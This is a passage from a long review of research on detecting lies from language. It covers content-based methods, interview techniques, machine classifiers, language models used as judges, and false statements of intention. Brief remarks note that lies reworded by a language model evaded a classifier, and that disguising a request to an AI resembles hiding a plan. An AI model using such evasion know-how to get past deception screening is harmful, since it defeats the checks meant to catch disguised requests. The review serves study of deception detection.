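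The experiment may have understated how well the method works, because only 46% of the participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details. A liar who doesn't expect a check has no reason to avoid checkable details. Among the 33 people who did expect one, the effect for checkable details rose to 0.64, but the effect for all details also rose, to 0.89, and both estimates are very imprecise with so few people. Psychologists can't easily make people expect a check in a laboratory, since they can't credibly threaten to pull security footage or interview witnesses. Police can, so the method might work better for them. They can also investigate the checkable details they're given, a practical benefit that the effect size doesn't measure.

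### Judging by detail alone

If counting details works best, people may detect lies better by ignoring other cues. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. In nine studies, people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, videos or live interviews. Those who could use any cue performed at about chance, while those told to consider only how detailed the statement was reached accuracies between 59% and 79%.

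People can improve by ignoring information because unaided judges mix detail with other impressions of the speaker and weigh them inconsistently. An instruction to use one cue removes much of that inconsistency.

The upper end of the range is harder to believe as a general result. Judging 79% of statements correctly from one cue would require an effect size of about 1.6, but DePaulo's meta-analysis found 0.30 for detail. The statements in the most successful studies must therefore have differed in detail far more than lies and truths usually do. A 2025 reanalysis also reproduced one of the studies but not another, which is further reason to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere. Still, the instruction requires no extra resources, and even the lowest accuracy in the range is above the 54% that people achieve unaided.

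Judges who rely on detail alone also need some idea of how much detail is enough. A talkative liar may well give more than a quiet truth teller, and there is more to describe about a holiday than a bus ride. In an experiment everyone describes the same kind of event, so judges soon learn what a typical statement looks like, but an investigator with one suspect and one story has nothing to compare it with.

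### Complications

Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) address this objection in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, and say that practitioners often raise it. Practitioners also complain that nobody can count details while conducting an interview. A single sentence about missing a friend at the entrance, for example, may contain seven details.

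They suggest listening for larger units, such as complications. A complication is something that happened to the speaker and made the situation more complex, like Lena going to the wrong screen. The similar item in CBCA has to be unexpected, but a complication does not, so a planned stop in another town on the way to a holiday counts. Liars should mention fewer complications because inventing them takes imagination and liars prefer to keep their stories simple.

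They pair this with two signs of lying, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies. Common knowledge details are things anyone could say about such an event, like the burglar's popcorn and explosions. Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not providing information. The paper's example is Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, who drove from London to Durham during the coronavirus lockdown. Asked whether he had told Johnson about the trip, Cummings said he had mentioned it at some point, but that both men had been ill and neither remembered the conversation in any detail.

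Using cues to truthfulness alongside cues to lying partly makes up for the missing cutoff. An interviewer who hears several complications and no clichés can be more confident than one who hears an account of medium length. But somebody still has to decide how many complications are enough.

Across 14 articles, truth tellers reported more complications than liars, with an effect size of 0.51 to 0.62, depending on whether the researchers counted a first telling, a second one or both. Truth tellers also gave more details in total, with an effect size of 0.28 to 0.45. Liars used more common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies, with effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.50. Complications therefore distinguished the two groups best, at about 60 to 62% accuracy, and they are easier to use than a count of details.

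But the researchers who introduced these cues also did the meta-analysis, and the studies they pooled were largely their own. Neequaye (2025), in *Reproducibility in lie detection research*, examined 30 publications on complications to see whether an outsider could audit them. The definitions were clear and consistent, and the published numbers looked as though they might replicate, but the detailed coding protocols and anonymised raw data were not publicly available. Their absence matters more for complications than for a measure like reaction time, because researchers produce the data by deciding what counts as a complication. If another team finds no effect, the original researchers can say that the team coded the statements wrongly, and outsiders can't check whether they are right.

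### Making the interview harder for liars

The cognitive approach tries to make liars give themselves away by changing the interview. It has three parts:

- The interviewer makes the task more demanding, for instance by asking for the story in reverse order. A liar who is already working hard to keep his story straight should struggle more.
- The interviewer encourages people to say more, for instance by playing a very detailed account of some unrelated event as a model. Truth tellers have more to add.
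- The interviewer asks something unexpected. The burglar has probably prepared an answer about which film he saw, but not about where the toilets were.

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (2017), a meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank, reported 71% accuracy for these techniques, against 56% for standard interviews. If that were right, a few changes to an interviewer's questions would improve accuracy as much as scoring a transcript on 19 criteria.

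The cognitive approach correctly classified 67% of truths and 67% of lies, which should give an overall accuracy of 67%, but the reported figure was 71%. The overall figure must therefore come from a somewhat different set of results.

Levine and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and found that the original meta-analysis had combined studies in which people judged the statements with studies in which a statistical procedure classified them. Statistical classification tends to score higher, for the reasons the childbirth experiment illustrates. The standard interviews in the comparison also had unusually low accuracy, which made the cognitive approach look better, and the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. When Levine and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately, the advantage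 of the cognitive approach was much smaller.

These problems are reason to doubt the fifteen-point improvement, but they don't refute the idea behind the approach. Encouraging people to say more still seems sensible, because nearly every method here works better with a longer statement.

### Strategic use of evidence

The methods so far look for signs of lying within a statement. Strategic use of evidence compares the statement with something the interviewer already knows. Suppose that a bus company's records put the burglar's travel card at a stop outside the house at 8.15 on Tuesday evening. An interviewer could proceed like this:

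1. Before the interview, she lists innocent explanations for the record. He might have changed buses there on his way to the cinema, or lent somebody his card.
2. She asks him to describe his evening in his own words, and doesn't mention the record.
3. She asks questions that cover the innocent explanations, still without mentioning it. How did he get to the cinema? Did he stop anywhere? Does anyone else use his travel card?
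4. She reveals the record and asks him to explain any contradiction.

An innocent man who changed buses there has no reason to hide it and will probably mention it by the third step. The burglar doesn't know about the record and doesn't want to place himself near the house, so he is likely to leave out the stop or deny being there. If the interviewer had started with the record, the burglar could have said that he changed buses there, and she would have learned nothing.

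The psychologists Maria Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag developed the technique with colleagues. In *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews* (2006), they had 82 Swedish police trainees each interview a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not.

Hartwig, Granhag and Luke later pooled the available experiments in *Strategic use of evidence during investigative interviews* (2014). Even in ordinary interviews, liars contradicted the evidence more than truth tellers did, with an effect size of about 1.1. When interviewers held the evidence back, the effect size rose to about 1.9, which is far larger than for any other method here and corresponds to roughly 83% accuracy.

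There are far fewer experiments on this technique than on CBCA, and the technique's inventors ran many of them. The experimenters also made sure that useful evidence existed and that the suspects didn't know about it. A burglar who remembers tapping his card outside the house can include the bus stop in his story from the start. Honest people sometimes contradict records too.

Still, the effect is large because a liar who doesn't know what the interviewer knows has to guess which parts of the truth are safe to admit, and he will sometimes guess wrong. This has little to do with how liars talk, and it can happen even if he isn't nervous, unimaginative or short of words.

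### Coaching and training

The CBCA criteria are easy to find online, so a liar could learn them and write a statement that meets them. The burglar, for example, could easily invent a detail such as a rude man with a bag of crisps.

Experiments suggest that coaching people to beat these methods partly works. Oberlader and colleagues cite research in which children and young adults who had learned the criteria scored higher than those who had not. In their meta-analysis, the methods had an average effect of 0.79 in the six studies with trained participants, compared with 1.07 in the rest. But the interval around 0.79 ran from −0.06 to 1.65, so coaching might make almost no difference or might defeat the methods completely.

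Some criteria are easier to fake than others. Coached liars readily add times, places, conversations and feelings, but in one German experiment they could not produce unusual details, complications or details they seemed not to understand, even when the experimenter told them to. If this result replicates, assessors who expect coaching should give more weight to the criteria that are harder to fake.

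A liar doesn't need to know about CBCA to defeat it, either. If the burglar went to the cinema on Monday, he can describe that visit and change the day, so almost everything he says will come from memory. The meta-analysis found no sign that such lies are harder to detect than complete inventions, although they should be. The average effect was 1.29 in studies of lies built around real experiences and 0.89 in studies of outright fabrications, a difference that could be chance. Only eight studies tested lies built around real experiences, so this is weak reassurance. Other experiments found that familiarity with an event affected CBCA scores more than whether the account was true, which suggests that a regular cinemagoer could invent a visit that scores well.

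Training the people who judge statements improves their accuracy a little. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found an overall effect of 0.33. Unlike the effects above, this one compares trained judges with untrained ones, in standard deviations of the judges' accuracy, so the formula Φ(g/2) doesn't apply. If each judge assesses 20 statements, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An effect of 0.33 would then raise accuracy by about four points, for example from 54% to 58%.

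Training made people better at recognising lies (effect size 0.42) but not truths (0.06). Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain this, because it should also have made them worse at recognising truths. Training that taught signs of truthfulness instead improved only accuracy on truths. Training based on verbal content had larger effects than training based on body language, tone of voice or a mixture of cues, as one would expect if the words carry most of the information.

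More expertise doesn't obviously help. In Oberlader and colleagues' meta-analysis, experts who applied CBCA or RM did no better than laypeople with some training (0.92 against 0.99). The figure for untrained laypeople was 1.12, though it came from only four studies. Vague criteria may be part of the problem. For example, a description of an interaction is supposed to be a chain of actions and reactions, but the definition doesn't specify how many are required.

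### Which methods have the best support

The table ranks the methods by how well the research supports them. Strategic use of evidence has the largest effect but is third because that effect comes from a few studies by researchers sympathetic to the method, and a smaller effect that has held up under critical testing can deserve more confidence. This ranking is a judgment call, and the method would move to the top if a couple of large independent studies replicated the effect.

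| Rank | Method | Pooled effect | Main weakness of the evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBCA and RM | 0.98 overall; about 0.5 for simple totals | Estimates depend on the correction for bias | A narrative of some length |
| 2 | Verifiability approach | 0.42 to 0.49 | Counting all details may work better | A narrative, and a speaker who expects a check |
| 3 | Strategic use of evidence | About 1.9 | Few studies, many by its inventors | An interview, and facts the speaker doesn't know about |
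| 4 | Judging by detail alone | 59 to 79% accuracy | Mixed results on reanalysis | A narrative, and similar ones to compare it with |
| 5 | Complications | 0.51 to 0.62 | Outsiders can't audit the coding | An interview that draws out a story |
| 6 | Cognitive approach | 71% accuracy claimed | Much smaller advantage on reanalysis | An interview the questioner controls |

Most of these methods need an account of something that supposedly happened. The account can be written or spoken, since CBCA and RM had about the same effect on written statements (0.92) as on spoken ones (1.05). But it has to be long enough for the presence or absence of details such as times, places and mishaps to be noticeable. Strategic use of evidence can work with a single denial, provided the interviewer has a fact that contradicts it.

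## Machine classifiers trained on human lies

A trained person needs a good deal of time to score a statement on the 19 criteria of CBCA. Software can score thousands of statements in seconds, and it doesn't need a list of criteria. Given enough statements labelled as lies or truths, a program called a classifier can find features that separate the two, including some that no psychologist has thought of. But some of the differences it finds may have nothing to do with lying.

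### How to build one

The collection of lies that researchers reuse most consists of 1,600 reviews of hotels in Chicago. Travellers wrote half of them, and paid online workers made up the other half. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier on these reviews, following the four usual steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one as a lie or a truth.
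2. Turn the text into numbers. Qu and colleagues counted the words in each review and gave less weight to words that appear in many reviews.
3. Train the classifier. The program gives every word a weight, positive if it points to a fake and negative if it points to a genuine review, and adjusts the weights until they reproduce the labels as closely as possible.
4. Test it on statements that played no part in the training.

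Their classifier used logistic regression, which adds up the weighted words in a review to get a score, s, and converts the score into a probability:

probability of a fake = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

Suppose the weights are 1.1 for "luxury", 0.9 for "husband" and 0.8 for "Chicago". (These three words did point to fakes, but the weights here are invented.) A review that uses each of them once and otherwise contains only neutral words scores 2.8, which gives a 94% probability of being fake. If "small", "bathroom" and "street" have weights of −0.7, −0.9 and −0.6, a complaint about a small bathroom on the street side scores −2.2, which gives a 10% probability.

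The fourth step matters because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly, much as 18 criteria could separate thirty childbirth stories. Most researchers use cross-validation. They divide the statements into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested. A harder test uses statements from a different collection. Qu and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.88 in cross-validation. F1 combines the share of fakes that a classifier flags with the share of flagged statements that are fake, and a perfect score is 1.

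Newer systems replace word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words or passages with similar meanings. Researchers can also take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled lies (fine-tuning). Or they can ask a large language model whether a statement is a lie, without fine-tuning it.

### Twenty-five years of results

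Loconte and colleagues found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers of this kind. Their average of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) is based on the 3,653 classifiers with enough information to compare, which used 97 datasets.

The average applies to an even mix of lies and truths. When 90% of statements are of one kind, the predicted accuracy rises to 83.6%, but always guessing the more common kind would be right 90% of the time.

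Loconte and colleagues also estimated how much each choice in building and testing a classifier changes its accuracy:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Dictionary counts and similar features | +1.5 |
| Transformer models, usually fine-tuned | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models, mostly just prompted | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
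| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation | −4.7 |
| Lies that nobody could verify | Lies that researchers could verify | +5.7 |
| Online experiments | Offline experiments | +18.5 |

(A transformer is a neural network that interprets each word in light of the words around it. Large language models are transformers too, but Loconte and colleagues count them separately.)

The source of the lies affects a classifier's accuracy much more than the choice of model does, so it is hard to say how detectable lies are in general. Classifiers may do better on lies from online experiments because these experiments provide more training examples. The true and false statements in them may also differ in more ways that have nothing to do with lying.

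The 4.7-point drop on new data is an average over tests that varied widely in difficulty. Moving from one set of hotel reviews to another is a small change, but some classifiers that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about plans. Only 24% of the classifiers were tested on a separate dataset.

Ground truth is often weak too. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.5%) relied entirely on verifiable statements. In another 110, researchers knew only that they had told people to lie, and in 75 they inferred which statements were lies from signs such as verdicts or readers' impressions.

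For labels based on impressions, the predicted accuracy is 12.8%. This can't be a real property of such classifiers, since reversing their answers would make them right 87% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that these labels occur almost only in material collected from websites, so their analysis can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The table's figures come from the same analysis, so they deserve some caution too, especially the small ones.

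The research also covers a narrow range of lies. Of the reports, 120 are about fake reviews, 46 are about past events, and only three are about intentions or promises.

### What a classifier learns from hotel reviews

The Chicago reviews and a companion set appear in 74 of the 289 reports, so any flaw in them affects a good part of the field. Loconte and colleagues point out that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while the fakes came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A program that could tell TripAdvisor users from Mechanical Turk workers would get a perfect score without picking up any sign of lying. The difference in source is a confound, a second difference between the groups that coincides with the one the researchers want to study.

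Qu and colleagues' results suggest that their classifier used both kinds of difference. Thirty words were among the most predictive in all ten rounds of cross-validation. "Small", "bathroom", "floor" and "street" predicted genuine reviews, which fits Reality Monitoring, because someone who stayed at the hotel knows how big the bathroom was. But "reviews", "helpful" and "Priceline" also predicted genuine reviews. Travellers mention other people's reviews and the site where they booked, and someone inventing a stay for a small fee has little reason to do either. These words may reflect where a review came from more than whether it is honest.

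The word "Chicago" was a sign that a hotel review was fake. Qu and colleagues think this is because people who invent reviews tend to use a hotel's full name, including the city. If they are right, fake reviews of Houston hotels might also use full names, but the word "Chicago" would not help identify them. When they tested classifiers on reviews from three other cities, one that scored broader patterns, such as an emphasis on brand names, did better than one that relied on individual words.

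The fakes are also unusually alike. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) found that about seven of the ten reviews most similar to each fake one were also fake. In two other collections of lies, the figure was about five, as expected by chance. Workers doing the same task for the same employer may well produce similar reviews, but a hotel owner praising his own hotel might write differently.

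A fairer dataset would have the same people write both the lies and the truths. Classifiers have done much worse on datasets like that.

### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has an accuracy ceiling of 70 to 75%. They note that CBCA and Reality Monitoring reach about 70%, the cognitive approach 71%, and automated classifiers 74.4%. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, the limit may come from the statements themselves.

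But 74.4% is an average, so it doesn't establish a ceiling on accuracy. It includes every eligible classifier in each report, even weak ones that researchers may have built only for comparison. Accuracy also varies widely, and Loconte and colleagues attribute 99.6% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimates of that variation imply that about 95% of new studies would have a true accuracy between 33% and 95%, and nearly half would be above 75%.

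The methods also agree less than they appear to. Simply adding up CBCA or Reality Monitoring criteria gives about 60% accuracy, and the 71% for the cognitive approach came from an analysis that mixed human judgments with statistical classification. With the other choices averaged out, the predicted accuracy of automated classifiers is 62% for offline experiments and 96.5% for datasets from mixed sources. An average of such different results could easily fall between 70% and 75% by coincidence.

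Confounds like the one in the hotel reviews probably raised many of the results above 75%, so those results don't show that lies are easy to detect either. Loconte and colleagues could not test for publication bias, which would usually make the average too high. The 74.4% figure can fairly be read as the typical published score on the kinds of lies that researchers have collected, mostly invented stories and reviews in English. Accuracy is probably lower on lies unlike those in the training data.

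Part of their argument still holds. If word choice held a lot of hidden information about lying, better language models should have extracted more of it by now, but they have gained only a few points. However, only 12 of the pooled reports used large language models, and researchers mostly prompted them without training them on lies, so it is too early to say that these models can't do better.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

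The strongest evidence against general verbal cues comes from Velutharambath and colleagues. Their three datasets, called DEFABEL, label arguments by what the writers believed rather than by the facts. They suspected that classifiers succeed by relying on patterns created by the way lies are collected.

The first dataset used 30 statements on which people disagree, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. German participants wrote arguments for the statements assigned to them, then reported whether they believed the statements. The dataset contains 1,031 texts, of which 643 were deceptive.

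One weakness of this design is that people may come to believe what they argue for. Someone who began as a sceptic about watermelon seeds might report believing in the danger afterwards, and the researchers would then label a deceptive text as honest. For the second dataset, the researchers asked people to choose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirm the choice and explain it. Each person then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. To raise the stakes a little, the researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 German texts, and a repeat in Britain produced 804 English ones.

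Because the same people wrote both kinds of text on the same topics, a classifier could not succeed by recognising a text's author or topic. None of the usual cues, including pronouns, negative emotion, hedging, sentence length and variety of vocabulary, had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three datasets.

The same cues were statistically significant in four older English datasets, but they were weak and sometimes changed direction. Honest texts tended to score higher for how authentic the writing sounds in two collections of opinions on issues such as abortion, while lies tended to score higher in a collection of one-sentence claims and in another about people's plans for the week. Liars used a more varied vocabulary in three of the four datasets, although they are expected to use a less varied one.

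Some of the contrast with DEFABEL comes from sample size. Velutharambath and colleagues required stronger evidence for each cue because they tested so many. With about a hundred cues and DEFABEL's 968 texts, a correlation would need to exceed roughly 0.11 (an effect size of 0.22) to meet that standard. With the 7,168 texts in the collection of one-sentence claims, 0.04 would be enough. A word-count cue of the usual strength, 0.26, would probably have shown up in DEFABEL, but a weaker one could easily have been missed.

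Classifiers can combine cues that are too weak to detect individually, but they did not detect deception reliably either. Velutharambath and colleagues tested simple models, fine-tuned models and prompted language models on topics absent from the training data. The trained models had F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8 on one opinion dataset, but nearly all of the models stayed close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing on DEFABEL.

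Low stakes can't fully explain these results. Participants in these experiments had little to lose, but the older datasets were also low-stakes, and classifiers found patterns in some of them. The opinion datasets may have involved stronger feelings, since people care more about abortion than about watermelon seeds.

A more serious objection is that DEFABEL contains no accounts of experienced events. An argument about watermelon seeds requires neither a memory nor an invented story, so Reality Monitoring, which compares the two, doesn't apply. The verifiability approach doesn't apply either, because the writers had no incriminating details to avoid. Their task resembled a school debate, in which people argue for positions they reject without feeling that they are lying. DEFABEL doesn't refute the content-based methods, because it doesn't test them on material where they should work.

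It does suggest that when people don't have to invent a story, their wording shows little sign that they disbelieve what they are saying. Many texts that people might want to screen, including most requests to an AI system, don't require the writer to invent a story.

### Lies inside true accounts

Real liars often tell the truth for most of a story and change only what they need to. Just five of the 289 reports focused on such embedded lies. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to describe something that had happened to them in the past two years, and to write another version with lies that would benefit them.

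One participant described driving home with their mother and dog when an older man ignored a stop sign and hit their car. The task was to exaggerate the damage to get more money. In the false version, the mother was thrown sideways and badly hurt her leg while protecting the dog. The dog, the traffic, the stop sign and the other driver appear in both versions.

Participants marked the false parts of their stories, which made up about a third of the words. They said nearly half of the lies drew on their own past experiences, and only a third came purely from imagination. Much of a false account was therefore true or borrowed from memory, which leaves Reality Monitoring little to detect.

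The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3, told the two versions apart 64% of the time, and one based on word counts did so 55% of the time. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on three other collections of lies. Its accuracy was 79% on those collections and 56% on the new accounts.

The differences in wording were small, with no effect size above 0.26 across the whole dataset. False versions were slightly longer on average (145 words against 132), although liars usually say less. This may be because many of the lies had to add something, such as an injury or a qualification. Classifiers did slightly better when more of the account was false. Lies made up 34% of the content of false accounts that the best model classified correctly and 29% of the content of those it missed.

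Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment suggests that lies based on real experiences are hard to detect, at least for software. The eight studies of such lies in the meta-analysis of CBCA and Reality Monitoring showed no sign of this difficulty, but the experiment was much larger. Marcus's request about the spreadsheet is an extreme case, because its only lie is a remark about scenario planning.

Liars can also use a language model to reword their lies. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that after this rewording, a classifier recognised only 9% of the lies it had previously caught.

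### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge a statement without any training on lies, and it can explain its verdict. Both would be useful if the verdicts were good. Miah and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuning on three collections:

| Statements | GPT-4o, shown a few labelled examples | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Court testimony | 79.6% | 69.6% |
| People describing acquaintances they like or dislike | 55.7% | 57.7% |
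| Chicago hotel reviews | 74.5% | 92.3% |

The most impressive result is on the hotel reviews, but a classifier can use differences between those from TripAdvisor and those from Mechanical Turk. The court results are weaker than they look, because there are only 121 recordings and their labels depend on the trial's outcome. A model could score well by recognising the kind of testimony that juries reject. Both models did only a little better than guessing on the descriptions of acquaintances, which come from an experiment in which the same people lied and told the truth.

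Language models often classify deceptive text as genuine. Qu and colleagues tested four models on the hotel reviews without giving them examples, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The models caught between 19% and 48% of the fakes. When they called a review fake they were usually right, so they had some ability to tell the difference but used a very high threshold for labeling a review fake. Describing typical patterns of fake and genuine reviews in the prompt raised accuracy by two to five percentage points.

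Velutharambath and colleagues found the same truth bias on DEFABEL, and the models' explanations suggest a reason. The prompt stated that an author may sincerely believe something false and that intention matters more than accuracy, but the models still tended to treat a text as honest if its claims were correct or if it expressed a personal opinion. Judging texts this way misses deception by a person who argues for a fact he privately rejects, and it may also wrongly flag a sincere believer in a flat earth as deceptive.

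Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did little to help them tell deceptive texts from honest ones. Smaller models then called too many texts deceptive, while larger ones went back to calling most of them honest.

The models also use some of the cues that psychologists recommend, but too rigidly. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1's explanation cited the presence or lack of specific detail. The model classified 67 reviews as lacking detail and labelled them all fake, but 13 were genuine. It classified the other 19 as detailed and labelled them all genuine, but seven were fake. Detail helped in this sample, but fake reviewers can invent it and genuine guests may leave it out.

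*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether language models detect lies better when they know the research on lying. The 700 test statements included hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Four language models judged each statement under seven theories of deception, including the verifiability approach, complications and truth-default theory. In half the runs, the model also received six passages from the theory's literature, chosen to match the statement.

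The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. Unaided people are right 54% of the time. Even without the passages, the models' instructions listed each theory's main principles, so the comparison shows only that adding the passages to a summary of the theories did not improve accuracy.

The theories mostly changed how often the models judged statements true, and hardly improved their ability to tell lies from truths. Accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, and was highest with details and complications. The share of statements judged true ranged much more widely, from 32.2% under the verifiability approach to 88.1% under truth-default theory. This makes sense, since a short text often contains little that anyone could check, and truth-default theory holds that most people are honest.

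Levine developed truth-default theory, but he took no part in building the theory-guided systems or calculating the results. The results are not especially favorable to his theory anyway. The system based on it was among the more accurate, but a model that labels nearly every statement true will miss most lies.

None of these studies used today's strongest language models, which may score higher. But the larger models that Velutharambath and colleagues tried were hardly better than the smaller ones, and a model that reads only the statement has no outside evidence to check it against.

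## Experiments on people who hide their plans

Hiding a plan is the form of human deception that most resembles disguising a request to an AI. Psychologists began testing lies about plans around 2011, partly because terrorist attacks had created demand for ways to screen airport passengers. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* defines a false intention as a future action that someone claims they will perform but doesn't intend to. If police stop a burglar on his way to a house and he says he is going to the cinema, the definition covers the cinema visit but not the burglary.

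### Why plans are different

Reality Monitoring in its original form doesn't apply to plans, because people can't remember events that haven't happened yet. But people do picture what they intend to do, using general knowledge and memories of similar occasions to build the scene. Psychologists call this episodic future thought. Someone who means to see a film tonight may already have imagined meeting a friend in the foyer, while someone lying about that plan has less reason to imagine it.

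*La intención es lo que cuenta* (Feijoo Fernández and Halty, 2018) reviews the early research on lies about intentions, including three experiments that asked people about these mental images. Between 93% and 100% of truth tellers said they had formed one while planning, but between 66% and 83% of liars also said they had pictured their cover stories. Truth tellers described their images in more words in the first experiment, but the two later ones found no clear difference in detail. A liar can also falsely claim to have formed an image.

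Honest statements about plans also tend to include few details, because people imagine the future in less detail than they remember the past. A liar can also plan his cover story carefully. The burglar could look up the film times and pick a seat, while an honest cinemagoer might choose a film and a seat when he arrives.

It is also harder to establish whether a stated intention was sincere. Someone who says they will join a gym and then doesn't may have meant it or may only have liked the idea. Researchers therefore assign the plans themselves. In the usual design, half of the participants prepare a mock crime and a cover story, the other half prepare a harmless errand, and an interviewer stops everyone before they can act. The experiment in the Gothenburg shopping mall followed this design.

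### Lies about plans and lies about the past

Feijoo Fernández and Halty describe two of the first experiments, which Aldert Vrij and his colleagues published in 2011. In one, passengers at a London airport told the truth or lied about what they would do at their destination. The lies were less plausible than the truths and contained more contradictions and fewer spontaneous corrections, but were just as detailed.

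The other experiment directly compared lies about plans with lies about past actions. Participants played undercover agents who had to deliver a package to a particular building. A friendly agent and an enemy agent each stopped them on the way, and another of each stopped them after the delivery. Participants told the truth to the friendly agents and lied to the enemy agents, so each gave a true and a false account both of what they were going to do and of what they had done.

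| | Past acts | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Less in lies | No difference |
| Plausibility | Lower in lies | Lower in lies |
| Accuracy of classification | 55% | 70% |

Surprisingly, plans were easier to classify than past activities, even though liars and truth tellers differed on fewer cues when they discussed plans. Practice may explain part of the gap, because the questions about the past always came second, after the liars had already lied once about the same mission.

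Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one task. They asked 292 people online to write about an activity from the past weekend or the coming one, and told some of them to invent it. They expected lies about the past to stand out more than lies about the future, but found no sign of this on any measure.

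The researchers had also predicted, before collecting any data, that true statements would be longer, more detailed and richer in specific names, places and dates. None of these predictions held. Only their prediction about concreteness did. Truth tellers said more about how they would carry out an activity, or had carried it out, with an effect size of about 0.5, which corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy.

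The researchers could not test plausibility, the cue that had worked for plans in both of Vrij's experiments. They dropped the measure because the two trained coders hardly agreed about which statements were plausible (a correlation of 0.11). Even if the cue is real, such low agreement makes it hard to use.

### Questions about planning

If a liar has prepared his cover story, an interviewer might learn more by asking about something he hasn't prepared. In the mall experiment, students who lied described their intentions in as much detail as students who told the truth. But truth tellers gave longer answers than liars when the interviewer asked how they had planned the errand, a question both groups had expected less.

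In another experiment in Feijoo Fernández and Halty's review, people with no travel plans invented a trip. They gave more detail than real travellers when asked about the trip's general purpose, but less when asked about transport. So a liar can give more detail than a truth-teller on some questions and less on others in the same interview, depending on which questions the liar expected.

Other researchers looked at the quality of the plans. Groups of three who had planned a real errand were more likely to mention splitting up at the shopping centre and to have thought about possible setbacks. This fits the finding that honest people say more about how they will do something. But the researchers warned that these signs were closely tied to the task. Splitting up, for example, would not apply to a person going to the cinema alone.

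The results are not consistent across studies. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, had some participants plan to install a virus on a network computer and others a harmless presentation program. The interviewer asked both expected and unexpected questions. Liars' and truth tellers' answers did not differ in plausibility or detail, whether people or software scored them. Deeb, Vrij and Evans (2023), in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, also found no difference between lies and truths when they interviewed people about an intended trip, although answers differed between cultures.

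Evidence can help even before a crime has taken place, because preparations leave traces. In one experiment, everyone visited a website, handled an envelope and collected a memory card, but only some had a criminal purpose. Liars' statements were more inconsistent than truth-tellers' when interviewers did not mention these traces until the end, but not when they revealed them at the start. This technique, the strategic use of evidence, seems to carry over from lies about past acts to lies about plans better than the amount of detail does.

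### Times, people and places

Information about time was the most dependable part of Reality Monitoring for past events. An early study of ferry passengers suggested that it might work for plans too, because passengers who told the truth about their travel plans gave more specific times than those who lied. In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with nearly the same setting, procedure and scoring, and found no such difference.

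Their replication had a statistical power of 0.77, meaning a 77% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find, so it could have missed a real effect. But a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence against an effect as well as for one, favoured no difference.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' first experiment on weekend plans, true statements contained more references to time than false ones. The difference disappeared in their second experiment, in which 385 people all wrote about the coming weekend.

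In the first experiment, liars also mentioned more people and places than truth tellers, and this result did replicate. It contradicts the verifiability approach, because someone could check these details. The difference at first seemed to come from a design mistake, since the researchers had given liars more specific instructions (such as "Going on a holiday to Spain with a friend") than truth tellers ("Going on a holiday"). When everyone got the same kind of instructions in the second experiment, the difference remained but shrank to an effect size of about 0.23.

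Perhaps liars over-prepare because they don't know how vague an honest plan usually is. This would fit the second experiment, where they spent longer on each word than truth-tellers did (3.2 seconds against 2.5). Or they may be bluffing, since it is hard to check a meeting that hasn't taken place. In a study at an airport, by contrast, false plans had fewer checkable details than honest ones. Passengers there may well have taken the possibility of a check more seriously than people writing at home.

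### Classifiers and stated plans

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a classifier on the word counts from their first experiment. It correctly classified 81% of the held-out statements about the coming weekend, a sample of only 31. On statements from the second experiment, its accuracy was 61% overall and 63% for participants who had followed the same procedure as in the first. The researchers think the 61% figure is closer to its true accuracy.

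Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, got a better result with a larger collection of 1,640 statements about people's most important activity outside work in the next seven days. Truth tellers described their own plans. Each liar was given an activity that a truth teller had named but that didn't apply to the liar, and pretended to be planning it. Both groups therefore wrote about the same sorts of activity, so a classifier could not easily tell them apart by topic.

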